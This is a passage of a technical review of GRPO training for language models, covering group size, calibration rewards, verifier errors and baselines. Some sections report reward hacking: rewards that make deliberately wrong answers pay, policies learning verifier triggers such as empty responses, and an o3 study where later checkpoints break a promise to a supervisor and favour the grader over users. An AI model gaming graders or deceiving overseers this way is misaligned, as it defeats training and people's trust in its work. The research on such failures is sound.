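*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) identifies which rewards give a model no incentive to be wrong on purpose. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer stated with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. The paper counts a reward as safe if f′(c)/(c − 1) and g′(c)/c are equal and never positive, and if f(c) is at least as large as g(c) as c approaches zero. The first condition makes honest confidence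 the best choice, and together the two conditions ensure that an answer more likely to be right never gets a lower reward on average. For RLCR, both ratios equal −2 at every confidence level.

Small changes to the reward can break these conditions. If the penalty for miscalibration in RLCR is doubled, an honest answer with a 25% chance of being right earns −0.125 on average, while a deliberately wrong one with zero confidence earns 0. Replacing the squared penalty with a logarithmic one causes the same problem, because an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right then earns −0.19 on average. Tan and colleagues found that models trained with such rewards can learn to answer some questions wrongly on purpose, or to abstain on them, while models trained with the safe rewards were less prone to this.

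They also show that summing the penalty scheme of Kalai and colleagues over all confidence targets below the stated confidence, with any positive weights, gives a safe reward. With a weight of 2(1 − t) for target t, the sum is exactly the RLCR reward. A model trained with RLCR is therefore in effect answering at every target at once, with less weight on the high targets, where errors are penalized most.

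The proofs are about average reward, but GRPO doesn't maximize average reward when it divides by the standard deviation. In the synthetic forecasting task, forecasting the true probability also earned the highest average logarithmic reward, yet the model trained with GRPO ended up forecasting 1% and 99%.

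## How surface features and checker errors earn credit

A correct response's length, layout, stock phrases and unnecessary steps all share its credit. These features become more common when they appear more often in correct responses than in wrong ones, which can happen through luck, extra rewards or verifier errors.

### Features that accompany success by chance

Take the earlier example of a habit, restating the problem, that appears in half of all responses and has no effect on success. In an evenly split group, the share of restatements among the G/2 correct responses has variance 0.25/(G/2), and so does the share among the wrong ones. The gap between the two shares averages zero, with a standard deviation of

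√(0.5/G + 0.5/G) = 1/√G

| Group size | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical gap between correct and wrong responses | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

By the group-standard-deviation identity, the push on the habit equals this gap times σ. An uneven group typically has a larger gap but a smaller σ. These effects cancel, so the typical push is 0.5/√G in every mixed group.

These random pushes mostly cancel across prompts. In a batch of 128 mixed groups of 16, or 256 mixed groups of eight, the average push is typically only 0.011 in size.

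When a feature is really associated with success, its pushes add up across groups. If 55% of correct responses restate the problem and 50% of wrong ones do, the average push in an evenly split group is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. Within one group of 16, the typical random push is larger, at 0.125. But over 100 batches, each averaged over 128 groups, the steady pushes add up to 2.5, while the random ones typically add up to about 0.11. A habit that spreads through a whole training run therefore probably has some real association with success, even if it doesn't cause it. The association has to hold among responses to the same prompt, because the group baseline removes any effect that comes only from the model restating easy problems more often than hard ones.

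Chance can still determine whether training reinforces or suppresses a feature specific to one problem, such as a particular substitution in an integral, just as it can for a solution method.

### Credit for an opening that every response shares

Some formulas favor a surface feature on every prompt. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026) examines tokens that several responses share, usually at the start. If all eight responses begin with the same words, those words should get no credit, because the advantages add up to zero. Dr. GRPO and DAPO give every token in a group the same weight, so the credit cancels in the first update after sampling.

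Standard GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length, so positive and negative advantages no longer cancel on tokens that all the responses share. Suppose four correct responses have 200 tokens each and four wrong ones have 400. Their shared opening gets a net credit of 4/200 − 4/400 = +0.01 instead of zero. If the correct responses were the longer ones, it would get −0.01. Short correct responses have the most influence on how the model begins, which favors short outputs whether or not they are better. A larger group doesn't remove this bias, because the bias comes from the length weighting.

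### Small bonuses in unanimous groups

Many trainers add a small reward for following a format or keeping to a length. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) warn in *EFRame* that these added rewards dominate the update when the responses in a group are all correct or all wrong.

Suppose all eight responses are wrong and one earns a format bonus of 0.1. The mean reward is 0.0125 and the standard deviation is 0.033, so that response gets an advantage of +2.65. A lone correct answer would get the same advantage, and so would a wrong answer with a bonus of only 0.01.

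In a mixed group, the bonus has its intended small effect. If four responses are correct, four are wrong, and half of each kind earn the bonus, it raises a response's advantage by about 0.2. In an all-wrong group where half the responses earn it, it raises the advantage by 2. A length penalty works the same way, so a response can get positive credit in an all-wrong group for being shorter than the others, and negative credit in an all-correct group for being longer.

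Small groups are more often unanimous. On a prompt with a 10% success rate, 66% of groups of four are unanimous, compared with 43% of groups of eight and 19% of groups of 16. When the reward includes a bonus, unanimous groups produce full-sized updates unrelated to correctness.

*EFRame* avoids the problem by using only right-or-wrong rewards. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation also helps, since the bonus in the example then produces an advantage of +0.0875, a tenth of the +0.875 for a lone correct answer. DAPO's rule of discarding groups that are all correct or all wrong would also work, as long as it is based on correctness and not total reward.

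### What one wrong mark does to a group

A verifier can make two kinds of error. A false positive accepts a wrong response, and a false negative rejects a correct one. In a group of eight with two correct responses, a single error changes the credit of every response:

| Verifier | Correct responses | Wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no error | +1.73 each | −0.58 each |
| Accepts one wrong response | +1.29 each | +1.29 for that one, −0.77 for the others |
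| Rejects one correct response | −0.38 for that one, +2.65 for the other | −0.38 each |

Verifier errors also create updates in groups that should have none. If all eight responses are wrong and the verifier accepts one, that response gets an advantage of +2.65. With a false-positive rate of 10%, at least one false positive occurs in 34% of all-wrong groups of four, 57% of groups of eight and 81% of groups of 16. A larger group is therefore more likely to reward a wrong answer on a problem the policy can't solve.

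*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes experiments by Plesner and colleagues in which flipping all the marks in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the error-free run. Flipping 10% of individual marks lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This may be because flipping a whole group turns all-wrong into all-right, which still gives no update, while flipping single marks turns unanimous groups into mixed ones, which do.

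### The threshold at which training fails

Let ρ⁺ be the false-positive rate and ρ⁻ the false-negative rate, and suppose errors depend only on whether a response is correct. The average credit for a behavior is (a − p) · w, where a is now its chance of getting a mark of 1 and p is the average chance over all responses. For a correct response, a is 1 − ρ⁻, and for a wrong one it is ρ⁺. Correct responses therefore lead by

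(1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) · w = J · w

J is Youden's index, which is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that marks at random. Whatever the group size, w is positive, so training favors correct responses on average when J is above zero and wrong ones when J is below zero.

Group size affects how reliably a single group follows the average. If the verifier rejects 35% of correct responses and accepts 35% of wrong ones (J = 0.3), and half of each group is correct, wrong responses get more total credit than correct ones in 13% of groups of four, 11% of groups of eight and 7% of groups of 16.

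Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived the same threshold for large groups and small steps. In their model, any J above zero eventually brings the success rate to 1, so verifier errors change only the speed of learning. They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs, with groups of eight, no KL penalty and artificial errors. The accuracies are averages of five runs:

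| J | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The model's accuracy began at 12.8%, so the sign of J correctly predicted whether it rose or fell. The size of J was a poorer guide to the size of the change. Accuracy fell by 12.6 points at J = −0.1 but rose by at most 3.2 points at J = 0.3. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing models write longer responses, which hit the length limit and get zero reward, adding false negatives. The runs stopped after two passes through the data, so they don't show whether the noisy runs would have caught up with the clean one.

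False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J. Rad and colleagues relate this to their formulas for late training, but those predict the opposite, since convergence is faster when there are no false negatives. The early phase of training offers a better explanation. On a prompt the model solves 13% of the time, a 70% false-negative rate leaves few accepted responses, so each gets a large advantage. A 70% false-positive rate makes acceptance common, so each accepted response gets a smaller advantage. With groups of eight, J · w is about 0.75 in the first case and 0.60 in the second.

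Real verifiers are usually well above the threshold. According to Gupta and Joshi, a rule-based checker on MATH-500 rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of about 0.9. A language model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, for a J of 0.5.

### Errors under a KL penalty

When training includes a KL penalty, verifier errors affect the final success rate as well as the speed of learning. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) extends Mroueh's calculation to noisy marks and proves that the success rate then settles at a lower value, because the errors weaken the effect of the reward but not the penalty. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, the model in the earlier example settles at about 50% instead of 68%.

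One proposed correction estimates the checker's error rates on labeled examples and replaces each mark r with (r − ρ⁺)/J, which equals the true mark on average. Here ρ⁺ is the rate at which the checker marks wrong answers correct, and J is 1 minus the sum of its two error rates. When Qwen3-0.6B was trained on grade-school mathematics with Dr. GRPO, its accuracy was 74.3% with clean marks and 69.4% with error rates of 10% and 20%. The correction raised the lower figure to 71.2%. With error rates of 40% and 50%, it raised accuracy from 48.4% to 56.3%.

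For Dr. GRPO, though, this correction can't identify any wrong mark. Subtracting the group mean cancels ρ⁺ and leaves the original advantages divided by J. AdamW largely cancels such a constant factor, but Fontana and colleagues show that it doesn't when there is a KL penalty. El Mansouri and colleagues used a KL penalty, so their correction weakened it relative to the reward. The weaker penalty could also explain why Llama-3.2-1B did better with corrected noisy marks (71.0%) than with clean ones (65.7%). Training on clean marks with a weaker penalty would test this.

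Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would undo the correction, so the method also estimates the standard deviation of the true marks. Small groups make this difficult. With 20% false positives and 10% false negatives, a group of eight with one accepted response gives a negative variance estimate, which the method has to replace with a small positive number.

### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

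A verifier can have a J close to 1 and still ruin training if its errors follow a pattern. Suppose 1% of responses start with a certain phrase, and the verifier accepts all of them but makes no other mistakes. The false-positive rate is at most about 1%. But a wrong response with the phrase gets the same credit as a correct one, and a policy that always used the phrase would get full reward without solving anything.

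Gupta and Joshi conclude that this matters more than how often a verifier errs. In arithmetic tasks by Egashira and colleagues, a verifier that accepted any response containing "python" brought accuracy down to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. When the trigger was opening with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time didn't spread. The damage tracked the product of the trigger's starting frequency and its advantage, which also determines which rewarded behavior takes over.

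Whether a policy finds such a trigger can depend on chance. Gupta and Joshi describe ten runs that used a language model as judge and differed only in their random seed. Five of them collapsed on MATH problems, and most of those five ended up giving empty responses, which the judge accepted.

A larger group gives the policy more chances to produce a trigger, but it also makes a real success more likely to appear in the same group. No experiment in the review separates these effects. Checker errors within a group tend to occur together. One audit found a correlation of 0.53 among the errors on eight responses to the same prompt, though shared difficulty may account for part of it. Gupta and Joshi list the interaction between correlated errors and group size as an open problem.

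### Random and wrong rewards that raised scores

Random marks have a J of zero, so they shouldn't improve a model. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that they sometimes do. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and measured the gain on MATH-500:

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
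| A particular incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (random marks) | 21.4 |
| The required format | 13.8 |

The result for the incorrect-answer reward is the most surprising. Correct responses never earned this reward and its J is negative, so accuracy should have fallen. The gains also depended on the model and the test. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release.

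*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to clipping. Random rewards raise and lower token probabilities in ways that cancel on average, but clipping limits some of these changes. Under a typical limit of 20%, the trainer stops raising a token that starts at probability 0.01 once it reaches 0.012, while a token at 0.85 can rise to 1. Clipping therefore favors habits from pretraining over rarer alternatives. In this model, one such habit was reasoning in computer code, which tended to accompany correct answers.

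Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. When they trained the same model on random marks with groups of 16, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. Accuracy often improved with clipping turned off and could decline with it on. A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 also improved without clipping, from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, before its training became unstable.

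They suggest instead that stronger models benefit because random marks do them less damage. With n correct responses in a group of G, random marks remove all the credit those responses should have received, which is n(G − n)/G before normalization. But this loss is the same for 2 correct responses in 16 as for 14. The formula also measures only lost credit, so it doesn't explain why accuracy would rise.

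Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this by showing models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the text exactly for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, and that only correct rewards gave stable gains on a new benchmark. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers, where it argues that training switches the model from reasoning to recall. However, it treats every question that the model newly got right as leaked, which assumes much of what it sets out to explain.

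Chen and colleagues reject contamination as the full explanation because the distilled Llama improved and a smaller Qwen2.5-Math model didn't improve as much. The Llama result is weak evidence, though, since they report signs of MATH-500 contamination in both the distilled model's base and its teacher.

Part of the gain may also come from low starting scores. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found discrepancies between the starting accuracies reported in *Spurious Rewards* and similar papers and those from official and standardized evaluations. They argue that training should at least beat the original model with a few worked examples in its prompt. If training only teaches a model to format its answers correctly, almost any reward might appear to work.

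These explanations are compatible, and the experiments so far don't show how much each contributes. The experiments also weaken other results, because 44 of the 46 training studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed used a Qwen model. A gain of a few points on MATH-500 from a new advantage formula is more convincing if training with random rewards doesn't produce the same gain.

### Why flawed actions persist

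When agents keep repeating useless actions, researchers often blame the credit that those actions get in successful attempts. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL*, point out that the same actions also appear in failed attempts, usually more often. If the policy takes an action with probability q and the action raises the risk of failure by r, its average advantage without normalization is −r(1 − q). Multiplying by its frequency gives the average push:

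−q · r · (1 − q)

This is always negative for a harmful action that the policy doesn't take every time, so training should make the action rarer. But in ALFWorld, a set of simulated, text-based household tasks, the model became more confident in some of its repeated actions as training went on.

Their explanation is gradient coupling, in which an update for one action also changes the probability of similar ones. Successive steps of an agent's task have nearly identical inputs, and the agent has few actions to choose from. When they trained on a single action at one step, other probabilities shifted too, and the probability of the same action in a different situation shifted most. Rewarding an action in a situation where it helps can therefore also make it more likely in situations where it doesn't help.

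Suppose this spillover adds a constant push of +0.03 to a flawed action with r = 0.2. The action's own push outweighs the spillover only while q is between about 0.18 and 0.82. An action that starts at 30% falls to 18% and stays there, while one that starts at 90% becomes more common. Liu, Wu and colleagues therefore recommend starting from a model that rarely takes flawed actions. They also train the model to label actions as good or bad, so that its internal representations of the two become less alike.

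### Growing sensitivity to the grader

Across many tasks, the feature most consistently associated with reward is doing what the grader wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether training makes models pursue that goal directly. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one reinforcement-learning run without safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents that gave opposite accounts of what the grader rewards.

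In one test, the model had to break a promise to a supervisor in order to finish a coding task. The table shows how often it did so:

| Version of o3 | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also increasingly followed the grader's supposed style preferences over those of users or developers, though the strength of the trend varied. When the conflicting preferences in the documents belonged to two other parties, such as users and developers, the models' behavior changed comparatively little over the run. Later versions are therefore unlikely to have simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

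Neither the o3 study nor the work on gradient coupling isolates the effect of group size. Højmark and colleagues compare points within a single run, and Liu, Wu and colleagues reason about average advantages, which don't depend on which responses a small group happens to contain.

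## What larger groups and steadier baselines change

With 512 responses per step, a trainer can sample two responses for each of 256 prompts, eight for each of 64 prompts, or 64 for each of eight prompts. Larger groups give a steadier baseline and fewer groups in which every response gets the same reward, but each step covers fewer prompts. If the total number of responses is fixed for the whole run, larger groups can also mean fewer updates. Studies of group size have held different things constant, which explains much of their disagreement about the best size.

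### A formula for the best size

Zhou and colleagues extended their analysis of pairs within a group to a whole step with B prompts and G responses to each. The expected squared error of the step's gradient is roughly

c₁/B + c₂/(BG) + c₃/(BG²)

Here c₁ measures how much the true gradient differs from prompt to prompt, c₂ is the noise from sampling responses, and c₃ is the extra noise from estimating the baseline. If the step has a fixed number of responses N = B · G, the error becomes

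(c₁G + c₂ + c₃/G) / N

The first term grows with G because each step covers fewer prompts, and the last term shrinks because the baseline improves. The sum is smallest at G = √(c₃/c₁). This value doesn't depend on N, so a trainer with ten times the compute should keep the same group size and add prompts or steps.

The minimum is very flat because the middle term is usually the largest and doesn't depend on G. The earlier estimate that baseline noise makes up about 1/G of the variance implies that c₃ is close to c₂. In that case, if the best size is 32, groups of 8 or 128 increase the error by only about 7%. An experiment would need many repeated runs to detect a difference that small.

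Zhou and colleagues tested the formula on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They used 1,024 responses per step, group sizes from 4 to 128, and five runs for each size. Training with groups of 32 gave the highest average accuracy at every checkpoint from step 300 to step 800, but most of the differences were not statistically significant.

They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, with one run per setting. The table shows test accuracy in percent:

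| Responses per step | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 | G = 64 | G = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 76.8 | 74.9 | 77.5 | 76.3 | 78.2 | 77.4 |
| 2,048 | 77.0 | 76.8 | 77.0 | 77.9 | 78.2 | 76.7 |
| 4,096 | 76.9 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 76.7 | 77.0 | 77.6 |

The best group size was 64 at the two smaller budgets and 128 at the largest, although the formula predicts no change. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the limited number of training problems caused this, but chance is at least as likely. Quadrupling the responses per step raised the average across group sizes by only 0.2 points, and with 1,024 responses, groups of four scored almost two points higher than groups of eight. These single runs are too noisy to show that 64 is better than 16.

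### Groups of two

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *It Takes Two* that GRPO doesn't need an accurate baseline. They compare GRPO, which contrasts right and wrong responses, with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. In their account, a larger group only supplies more samples for the same contrast. The contrast reduces noise because right and wrong responses to one prompt have much in common, and subtracting their score vectors cancels the shared part.

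Wu and colleagues compared groups of two and 16 on MATH and on 7,500 problems from DAPO-Math-17k. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on both datasets, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on MATH only. With either group size, training made ten passes over the problems and used 512 responses per update. Pairs therefore required 150,000 responses, compared with 1.2 million for groups of 16. They found that training with pairs took 21% of the time and kept 98.1% of the performance achieved with groups of 16.

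That percentage includes what the models could already do before training. Averaging their results over five benchmarks and the five combinations of model and training set gives:

| | Untrained | G = 2 | G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 22.4% | 38.3% | 39.4% |
| pass@32 | 51.6% | 57.7% | 57.8% |

Pairs kept about 94% of the gain in accuracy and nearly all of the gain in pass@32 with an eighth of the responses. This is still a good result, and it fits Plyusov and colleagues' finding that pairs preserved performance over many attempts.

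The comparison between pairs and groups of 16 doesn't show which is better for the same compute. The runs with pairs used a learning rate eight times as high and made only about 290 updates, compared with about 2,340 for groups of 16. In a longer comparison on MATH, Wu and colleagues replaced pairs whose two samples got the same reward with new samples, as in DAPO, and pairs overtook ordinary groups of 16 in less time. But that comparison changed the sampling rule as well as the group size.

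They also argue that pairs explore hard problems as well as larger groups do, given the same total number of responses. The arithmetic supports this. On a prompt with a 5% success rate, one group of 16 is mixed 56% of the time, and at least one of eight pairs is mixed 55% of the time. But in the main experiment, pairs got only 20 responses per problem over the whole run, while groups of 16 got 160. If the policy solved a problem 2% of the time and didn't improve during the run, it would have a 33% chance of sampling at least one correct response in 20 tries and a 96% chance in 160.

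### Larger groups in longer runs

In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger set of experiments, using about 120,000 Nvidia H200 GPU-hours. They treated the total number of responses in a run as the product of problems per batch, responses per problem and number of updates. In their main experiments, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on an easy set and a hard set of problems. Before training, the model solved the easy problems 30% to 60% of the time and the hard ones at most about 6% of the time.

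With 32 problems per batch, runs with small groups improved quickly for the number of responses used and then leveled off. Runs with larger groups started slowly but kept improving, so the best group size rose with the total budget. On the easy set, the best size stopped rising at 512, and groups of up to 2,048 did no better. On the hard set, it leveled off at a smaller size, and groups of 512 ended with lower accuracy.

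Smaller groups work better on hard problems, even though a larger group is more likely to contain a success. Cheng and colleagues point out that with very large groups, most responses go to problems the policy still can't solve. The same budget allows more updates with smaller groups, which helps on the problems within reach.

In these runs, larger groups also mean larger batches. With 32 problems per batch, groups of eight give 256 responses per update and groups of 512 give 16,384. Some of the advantage of large groups in long runs may therefore come from the larger batch. Cheng and colleagues checked this by fixing the batch size, for example at 8,192 responses. The best group size still rose with the number of updates on the easy set, but it went up and down without a clear trend on the hard set.

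The easy-set result conflicts with the formula of Zhou and colleagues, in which the best group size doesn't depend on training length. One possible reason is that the formula uses fixed constants, while the policy's success rates change. After many updates on easy problems, most success rates are close to 1, and standard GRPO then needs large groups to approximate its large-group weighting. Another possible reason is that training reuses a limited set of problems. When Cheng and colleagues cut the training set from 6,000 problems to 500, the best group size at high budgets fell from 512 to 256.

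They also found that, at equal compute, groups of eight left some problems almost unsolved even on the easy set, while groups of 128 spread the progress more evenly. They attribute the uneven progress to interference, in which an update that helps on one problem hurts on another. On the hard set, smaller groups made the policy more reliable on a subset of problems, and larger groups reduced the number it never solved. Policies trained with the two sizes can therefore have similar average accuracy but differ in which problems they solve and how reliably.

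### When the prompts already give mixed groups

A larger group estimates the baseline more accurately, and its responses less often all receive the same reward. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) helps to separate these two effects by comparing group sizes with and without prompt selection.

The curriculum sorts prompts into nine bins by how many of eight attempts the untrained model got right. It keeps a running estimate of how mixed the groups from each bin are and tracks the uncertainty of each estimate. For each place in the batch, it draws a random value from every bin's estimate and takes a prompt from the bin with the highest draw. It mostly picks bins that give mixed groups but still tries the others occasionally.

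The experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B on DeepScaleR, a collection of competition-style mathematics problems, for 250 steps. Koyluoglu tuned the learning rate for each setting and ran each one twice. With 128 responses per step, the accuracies were:

| Prompts × responses | Random prompts | Selected prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 32 × 4 | 40.9% | 42.9% |
| 16 × 8 | 41.4% | 42.3% |
| 8 × 16 | 41.5% | 42.3% |
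| 4 × 32 | 41.6% | 42.5% |

The largest groups did best with random prompts, but the smallest did best with selected prompts, because fewer of their responses were wasted and they could cover more prompts. This suggests that larger groups often help mainly because they are more likely to contain responses with different rewards, and less because they steady the baseline.

The evidence for the reversal is suggestive at best. Koyluoglu gives standard errors for the curriculum's average effect, which imply an error of about 0.8 points for the difference between two individual settings. Every difference within a column of the table is smaller than that. The curriculum's gain also did not correlate with the share of unanimous groups it removed. It correlated strongly with how much difficulty varied within a step (r = 0.88), but directly increasing that variation helped much less than the correlation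 predicted.

A robotics experiment by Deng and colleagues is consistent with this. Their method recovers some signal from unanimous groups by also scoring the quality of each attempt. With 512 attempts per update, it improved greatly on the ordinary method for groups of eight, less for groups of 16 and almost not at all for groups of 32. As the groups grew, fewer were unanimous, which left less signal to recover.

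*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested group sizes of 4, 8 and 16 with a different group-based algorithm, which refills the batch to obtain mixed groups. Each update to Qwen3-1.7B-Base used 32 groups, so larger groups also meant more responses per update. Increasing the group size from 4 to 16 raised single-attempt accuracy from 46.5% to 46.9% and pass@32 from 73.2% to 75.1%. These results come from one run per size, but once the groups are mixed, quadrupling the number of responses seems to add little to single-attempt accuracy and somewhat more on problems the model rarely solves.

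### Groups without a shared prompt

de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Without Critics?*, applied GRPO to standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart or making a simulated humanoid walk. They tried groups of eight and larger, with ten runs per setting and a budget of one million simulation steps. Groups of eight generally did best.

In these tasks, the episodes in a group come from parallel copies of the simulation with random starting states, not from a shared prompt. An episode can beat the group average because it started in an easy position, and a larger group doesn't remove this error. GRPO also did much worse than PPO, which uses a learned critic, on every task except the pole task.

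Larger groups allowed fewer updates in the million steps, but small groups mostly kept their advantage when the researchers compared runs after equal numbers of updates. De Oliveira and colleagues suggest that this is because smaller groups mix fewer unrelated episodes. That doesn't fully explain the result, since eight episodes drawn at random are on average as varied as 64. The explanation also has little bearing on language models, because the responses in each of their groups share a prompt by design.

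### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | Model and data | Sizes | Held fixed | Best size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Three models, 1.5B to 7B; MATH and DAPO-Math | 2, 16 | Passes over the data | 16, narrowly, with eight times the responses |
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct; GSM8K | 4–128 | 1,024 responses per step | 32, mostly within error |
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B; MATH | 4–128 | 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 responses per step | 64, 64 and 128, single runs |
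| Koyluoglu | Qwen3-1.7B; DeepScaleR | 4–32 | 128 responses per step, 250 steps | 32 with random prompts, 4 with selected ones |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct; easy problems | 8–2,048 | Total responses, 32 problems per update | Rises with the budget to 512 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct; hard problems | 8–512 | Total responses, 32 problems per update | Rises, then levels off below 512 |
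| de Oliveira and colleagues | Small networks; control tasks | 8–128 | One million simulation steps | 8 |

Some of these results are compatible. When the number of passes over the data is fixed, pairs finish those passes with far fewer responses. Larger groups do better in long runs, where smaller ones have stopped improving. A developer with one day of compute could therefore be right to choose a smaller group than a developer with one month.

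The need for large groups also depends on prompt difficulty. Many random prompts from DeepScaleR are so easy or so hard that the responses in a small group all succeed or all fail. In Cheng and colleagues' easy set, every problem starts with a success rate near one half, so even a group of eight almost always includes both successes and failures at first. Large groups become necessary there later, as the policy improves.

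The learning rate is easy to overlook when comparing group sizes. When Koyluoglu doubled it for steps of four prompts with four responses each, accuracy fell from 41.0% to 36.9%, a larger change than any effect of group size in the same experiments. A comparison that uses one learning rate for every group size may mostly measure which size works best at that rate.

### Where training ends on a two-answer question

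Accuracy during a run doesn't show what the policy would settle on if training continued. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) calculated this for a question with two possible answers. They looked for a stationary policy, which further GRPO training would leave unchanged, assuming a KL penalty of strength β and no clipping.

Let q be the reference model's probability of giving the better-rewarded answer, and π its probability under the final policy. For groups of two,

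π = ½ · [1 − β/γ + √((1 − β/γ)² + 4(β/γ)q)]

The margin γ is the chance that the better answer gets a higher reward than the other one, minus the chance that it gets a lower reward. For very large groups,

π = [1 + 2β²q + √(1 + 4β²q(1 − q))] / (2(1 + β²))

Suppose the better answer is always marked right and the other always wrong, so that γ = 1. With q = 0.2 and β = 0.04, which was the default β in a popular training library, the final policy gives the right answer 96.8% of the time with pairs and 99.9% with large groups. Even if the right answer starts out extremely rare, its final probability is at least 1 − β for pairs and 1/(1 + β²) for large groups, provided that its initial probability isn't zero and training continues long enough to sample it.

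The large-group formula leaves out both the margin between answers' reward rates and the random variation in rewards for a given answer. Taken literally, it implies that the model will favor one answer as strongly on a question whose answers earn a reward 51% and 49% of the time as on a question with a certain answer. If rewards for the same answer vary, however, the standard deviation that GRPO divides by is larger, and the margin matters again.

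For example, suppose marks are independent, and the better answer earns a 1 in 60% of cases while the other answer earns a 1 in 40%, so the margin is 0.2. With the same q and β, a model trained on groups of two ends up giving the better answer 85% of the time. For large groups, the figure is about 92%, calculated by putting the full standard deviation of the marks into Vojnovic and Yun's stationarity condition.

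Using large groups instead of pairs acts like weakening the KL penalty. Large groups behave as if β were multiplied by the standard deviation of the marks, which is never above 0.5, so a trainer using pairs could get a similar final policy by lowering β. With either group size, the policy comes to favor one answer much more strongly than the evidence supports, and without a KL penalty it would end up giving the better answer 100% of the time.

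### A running estimate for each prompt

A larger group improves the baseline by buying more responses. Other methods improve it with information from outside the group. Single-stream Policy Optimization (SPO), from Xu and Ding, remembers how often the policy has solved each prompt and needs only one new response per prompt:

1. Before training, the trainer samples a few responses to every prompt to get a first estimate of its success rate.
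2. At each step, it samples one response to each chosen prompt and subtracts that prompt's stored estimate from the mark.
3. It then normalizes the advantages across the whole batch and updates the policy.
4. It also updates the stored estimate, first reducing the weight of old results according to how far the policy has moved since it last saw the prompt.

The estimate is calculated from two running counts, one for successes and one for failures. If they stand at 2 and 6, the estimate is 0.25 and a success gets an advantage of +0.75 before normalization. If the trainer then reduces both counts by 10% and adds the new success, they become 2.8 and 5.4, and the new estimate is 0.34.

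SPO doesn't group responses, so it has no unanimous groups and no response has to wait for slower ones. In a simulation of agents whose tasks vary greatly in length, avoiding that wait made training 4.35 times as fast. Xu and Ding trained Qwen3-8B with each method and tested the models on five hard mathematics benchmarks. When they took the most common answer among 32 responses, SPO's accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher than GRPO's. SPO's pass@k was also higher at every k they tested.

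SPO also samples uncertain prompts more often, weighting a prompt with estimated success rate v by roughly √(v(1 − v)). Based on ablations, Xu and Ding attribute the gains to the baseline and the batch-wide normalization. But the main comparison with GRPO combines all three changes, and Koyluoglu's results suggest that prompt selection alone can add a point or more.

The main danger is a stale baseline estimate. Suppose training on other problems has raised a prompt's success rate from 0.25 to 0.6 since the prompt was last sampled. If the baseline is still 0.25, a success gets an advantage of +0.75 and a failure gets −0.25, so the average advantage is +0.35 when it should be zero. The update is then partly committal, meaning that it tends to reinforce whichever responses were sampled, though the error only adds noise and doesn't change the expected update. Normalizing advantages over the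 batch removes an error that all prompts share, but not errors that differ between prompts.

The estimates get more stale the less often prompts return. In Koyluoglu's 250-step runs, each prompt appeared between 0.03 and 0.21 times on average, so an estimate for each prompt would almost never have been refreshed. Koyluoglu's curriculum therefore pools prompts into bins.

### Borrowing from other prompts

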